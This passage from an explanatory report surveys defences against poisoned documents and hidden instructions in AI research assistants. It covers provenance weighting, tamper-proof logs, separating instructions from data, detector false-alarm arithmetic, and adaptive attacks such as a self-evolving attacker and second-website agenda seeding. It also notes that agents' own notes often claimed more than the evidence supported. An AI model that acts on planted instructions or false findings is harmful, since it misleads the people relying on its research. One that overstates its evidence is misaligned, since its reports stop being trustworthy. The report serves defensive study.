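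That works for the general-knowledge questions in these tests, all of which are older than the model. It would help much less with a drug trial published last month, which wasn't in the model's training data. The first stage may also go wrong on narrow scientific subjects, where a trial, its preprint and its follow-up study can resemble one another as closely as planted documents do. When Zhou and colleagues varied the style and argument of the planted documents, the attack succeeded no more than 9 percent of the time, but what the model learned in training may explain that result too.

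### Reputation, signatures and logs

Another defence weights documents by provenance. Luo and colleagues review one method that calculates a source's authority from the links between sources, and another that estimates how easily an outsider could add text to a publisher's pages. The first assumes that attackers can't easily corrupt respected sources, which fails when someone edits a page on a trusted site. In the scientific literature, Cureus lent bixonimania the credibility of a peer-reviewed journal. Xiang and colleagues left rankings and dates out of RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate them.

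Publishers could also sign their papers digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the publisher can produce and anyone can check. It shows that the file came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since, so it would expose a hijacked journal or an altered copy. But it doesn't show that the paper is true, so Preprints.org could have signed the bixonimania preprints in good faith.

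A log of what an assistant reads can help people trace the damage from an attack, though it won't stop one. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, while the application itself logs the agent's actions and a fingerprint of every file involved. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if they do. The agent has no tool for writing to the application's log.

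The agent's own notes would be poor evidence of what it did. In an earlier test of nine models by the same company, the most common failure was claiming more than the evidence supported, which the AI judges found in 31.4 percent of assessments. An independent log could help a university find every project that had used a dataset later found to be false, the problem Gyevnár raised about altered data.

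Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research prompts, and their assistant scored highest. However, they did the scoring themselves, and they measured the quality of the work rather than the systems' resistance to attack.

### Separating instructions from data

Other defences are meant to stop models from following instructions in the documents they read. Luo and colleagues describe some that mark where outside text begins and ends, and others that train the model to follow instructions only from a separate channel. A stricter approach fixes the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. This should prevent leaks like ShadowLeak, because a hidden instruction in an email couldn't add a web request to the plan.

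But a deep research agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads, so a fixed plan can protect actions such as sending messages but not the direction of the research. None of these methods stops a false finding either, because a false finding contains no instruction.

Qian and colleagues tested a simple form of separation in their October 2026 study of llms.txt, a file in which a website's owner describes the site for AI systems. They ran 24 tasks under five conditions, with the same ordinary evidence each time. A hostile file misled the model in at least 21 of 24 responses when the model received it in full. When a program removed the text and passed on only the web addresses, the model adopted the attacker's suggestion in none of the responses, except possibly one that was unclear.

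This is a large difference for such a simple measure, though no adoptions in 24 responses is consistent with a true rate of about 12 percent. The test didn't involve opening the links, and an attacker could put the same text on the pages they lead to. Qian and colleagues propose further safeguards, including limits on file size and redirects, and independent confirmation of high-stakes claims. Their software passed all 30 checks of its file handling and access rules, but those checks didn't involve a language model.

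An assistant can't ignore a paper's description of itself, as it easily can with a website's, because the paper's findings are in its text.

### Why most alarms are false

An index operator could scan the whole corpus for planted documents and delete them. The difficulty is that planted documents are probably rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 documents are planted, and that a detector catches 95 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine documents:

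$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \text{ correct alarms}, \qquad 99{,}900 \times 0.01 = 999 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only 95 of the detector's 1,094 alarms, about 9 percent, are correct. An operator who deleted every flagged document would lose more than ten genuine documents for each planted one removed. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would take 182 hours and still leave five planted documents in the corpus. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine document in 1,050, whereas the embedding detector described earlier wrongly flags about one in twenty.

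A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Applied to the 1,094 flagged documents, it would keep about 90 planted ones and 10 genuine ones, so about nine in ten of the documents still flagged would be planted. In practice, both detectors may flag the same unusual but genuine papers.

The same detector is more reliable on the search results for a question that someone is attacking. If one in ten retrieved documents is planted, about 91 percent of the documents it flags are planted. But an assistant can't identify the attacked questions in advance, so it has to run the detector on all of them. If it retrieves 20 papers per question and none are planted, it would discard at least one genuine paper for 18 percent of questions.

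Simple filters are much less accurate than the imaginary detector. One common filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the assumption that attack texts read unnaturally. Zhou and colleagues found that the perplexities of planted and genuine texts overlapped considerably. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) concludes that rephrasing, perplexity filtering and checking the consistency of search results are all ineffective against poisoning, and recommends security audits and provenance checks instead.

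### Attackers who know the defence

A defence may work well until attackers learn about it, so researchers need to test it with adaptive attacks, but they rarely do. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed in November 2026, 14 tested a defence, and almost none of those used an attack adapted to it.

Luo and colleagues did run one such test in their experiment with buying advice. They had the attacker mention the invented measure on a second website to get around their labels for terms found in only one source. The table shows how four defences performed, with averages for two models.

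| Defence | Best product won despite agenda seeding | Attacker's product won with two websites | Tokens per run with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 18.8% | 10,400 |
| Detecting hidden instructions | 73.1% | not tested | 17,600 |
| Anchoring to the original question | 75.0% | not tested | 10,300 |
| Requiring several independent sources | 66.2% | 6.9% | 10,700 |
| Labelling single-source terms | 78.1% | 17.5% | 10,500 |

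The second website made labelling almost useless. Requiring several sources still worked against this attack, although nobody had designed the attack to defeat that defence. But it also made the best product win less often than with no defence, mainly because the agents made no recommendation in 22.5 percent of runs under agenda seeding, which a doctor might still prefer to a false one.

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the attacker's role. Their program keeps up to ten strategies, each a plain-language description of how to write a misleading document. A language model compares the attempts that worked with those that failed, rewrites the strategies, and keeps the best. The defending agent then receives a description of the strategies and a warning to check documents that match them. They ran three rounds of attack and defence on five models and three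 sets of questions that take several searches to answer.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tested AuthChain, an existing attack that uses a fixed method. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and question collection.

| Attack | Defence | Agent relied on the false document | Agent refused because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | before update | 51% | 5% |
| AuthChain | after update | 24% | 14% |
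| Self-evolving, round 1 | before update | 27% | 48% |
| Self-evolving, round 1 | after update | 17% | 44% |
| Self-evolving, round 3 | before update | 16% | 49% |
| Self-evolving, round 3 | after update | 17% | 48% |

Wang and colleagues count both outcomes as successes, which gives the self-evolving attack a final success rate of 65 percent, compared with 38 percent for AuthChain after the defence was updated. Most of the self-evolving attack's successes were refusals, though. AuthChain was better at getting agents to rely on a false document, both before and after the update.

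Many of these refusals occurred because the agents' instructions required them to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other, and not to use their own knowledge. A research assistant that could describe both sides of a disagreement would probably refuse less often. Even so, the result supports the earlier conjecture that creating doubt is easier than changing an answer, and the pill's maker may only want to create doubt about the risk of falls.

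The defender also received a full description of the attacker's strategies, which no real operator would have. In the first round on HotpotQA, this advantage cut the attacker's total success rate from 69 to 16 percent with the model GLM-5.1, but only from 71 to 60 percent with Qwen-Turbo.

Wang and colleagues found that keyword and perplexity filters made almost no difference to their attack, while RobustRAG helped moderately. Where RobustRAG's guarantee applies, an attacker can't defeat it by writing better documents, because the proof covers any text. But Luo and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only a single round of searching. In a deep research agent, planted documents from the first round can influence what the agent searches for next, and planted documents may then outnumber genuine ones.

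### What the defences cost

Added running time is the easiest drawback of these defences to measure. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG, and RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long because it called the model 11 times per question. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. An agent that made 50 searches and used RobustRAG for each would need 550 calls.

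Defences can also make answers less accurate when there is no attack. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG, a rival to their own system, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 76 to 45 percent and the small Llama model's from 71 to 61 percent. Xiang and colleagues found no such loss on RealtimeQA. The loss probably depends on the model, the questions and how carefully the system is set up.

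Stricter rules about sources also exclude good evidence. An assistant that reads only peer-reviewed papers would miss a preprint about a new danger until a journal published it, which can take months. Even choosing a narrower database has a drawback, as the comparison of PubMed with OpenAlex showed.

Weighting papers by citations, journal or institution favours established authors. It ranks a genuine first paper from a little-known hospital low along with forgeries, because both have few citations and no famous names.

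Voting favours the majority view, even when that view is out of date. Suppose nine small, old studies found no added risk of falls and a large new trial finds an added risk. RobustRAG's vote would be nine to one for the old answer, and its guarantee would protect that answer. TrustRAG might also favour the old answer, because a model's memory contains more about the old studies than the new trial.

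Labelling doubtful sources avoids some of these drawbacks because the reader can still see the sources. In Luo and colleagues' test, the labels wrongly marked only 3.8 percent of cases and, unlike requiring several sources, didn't lower accuracy when nobody was attacking. But they also stopped fewer attacks, so developers have to decide whether stopping more attacks matters more than avoiding these drawbacks.

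### What each group can check

Developers control the system, libraries choose which tools to offer, and researchers see the answers, so each can check different things. The table lists some practical checks and the evidence for them.

| Who | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Compare every cited DOI with a retraction feed | Open models recognised only 12 to 18 percent of retractions from memory |
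| Developers | Answer from each passage separately when an error could do harm | Xiang and colleagues' proof, for single searches with enough useful genuine passages |
| Developers | Keep a log that the agent has no tool to change | A working system, but no test under attack |
| Developers | Retest each defence with an attacker who knows about it | In one peer-review experiment, detection fell from 99 to 24 percent |
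| Libraries | Ask suppliers which indexes they use and how soon they remove withdrawn papers | One bixonimania preprint stayed online for 23 months |
| Libraries | Ask a tool about recently retracted papers before buying it | The same kind of test exposed the weakness in three open models |
| Libraries | Scan PDFs in their own repositories for hidden text | A detector caught all 17 known arXiv examples it was given, though many were near-copies |
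| Researchers | Open the cited paper and read the relevant passage | 48 percent of references from five chatbots were complete misses |
| Researchers | Count the papers that address the question directly | Five added true texts cut CorruptRAG's success on Natural Questions from 88 to 50 percent |
| Researchers | Find out who else uses an unfamiliar measure | Labels for single-source terms cut agenda seeding from 20 to 15 percent, but a second website defeated them |
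| Researchers | Run a provenance audit on an unfamiliar dataset | No full successes in 150 runs, without an adaptive attack |

The evidence for the libraries' checks is mostly indirect. Experiments and known cases show that the problems exist, but not that asking suppliers about them leads to safer tools. Evidence for reading the cited papers is also limited. A careful reader will catch an invented reference or a misquoted result, but may not recognise a well-written forgery.

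Nobody has time to do all this for every source in every answer. The voting example suggests starting with questions that only two or three papers address directly, especially if someone will act on the answer. For the doctor, that means checking the papers on the rare drug interaction before those on falls.
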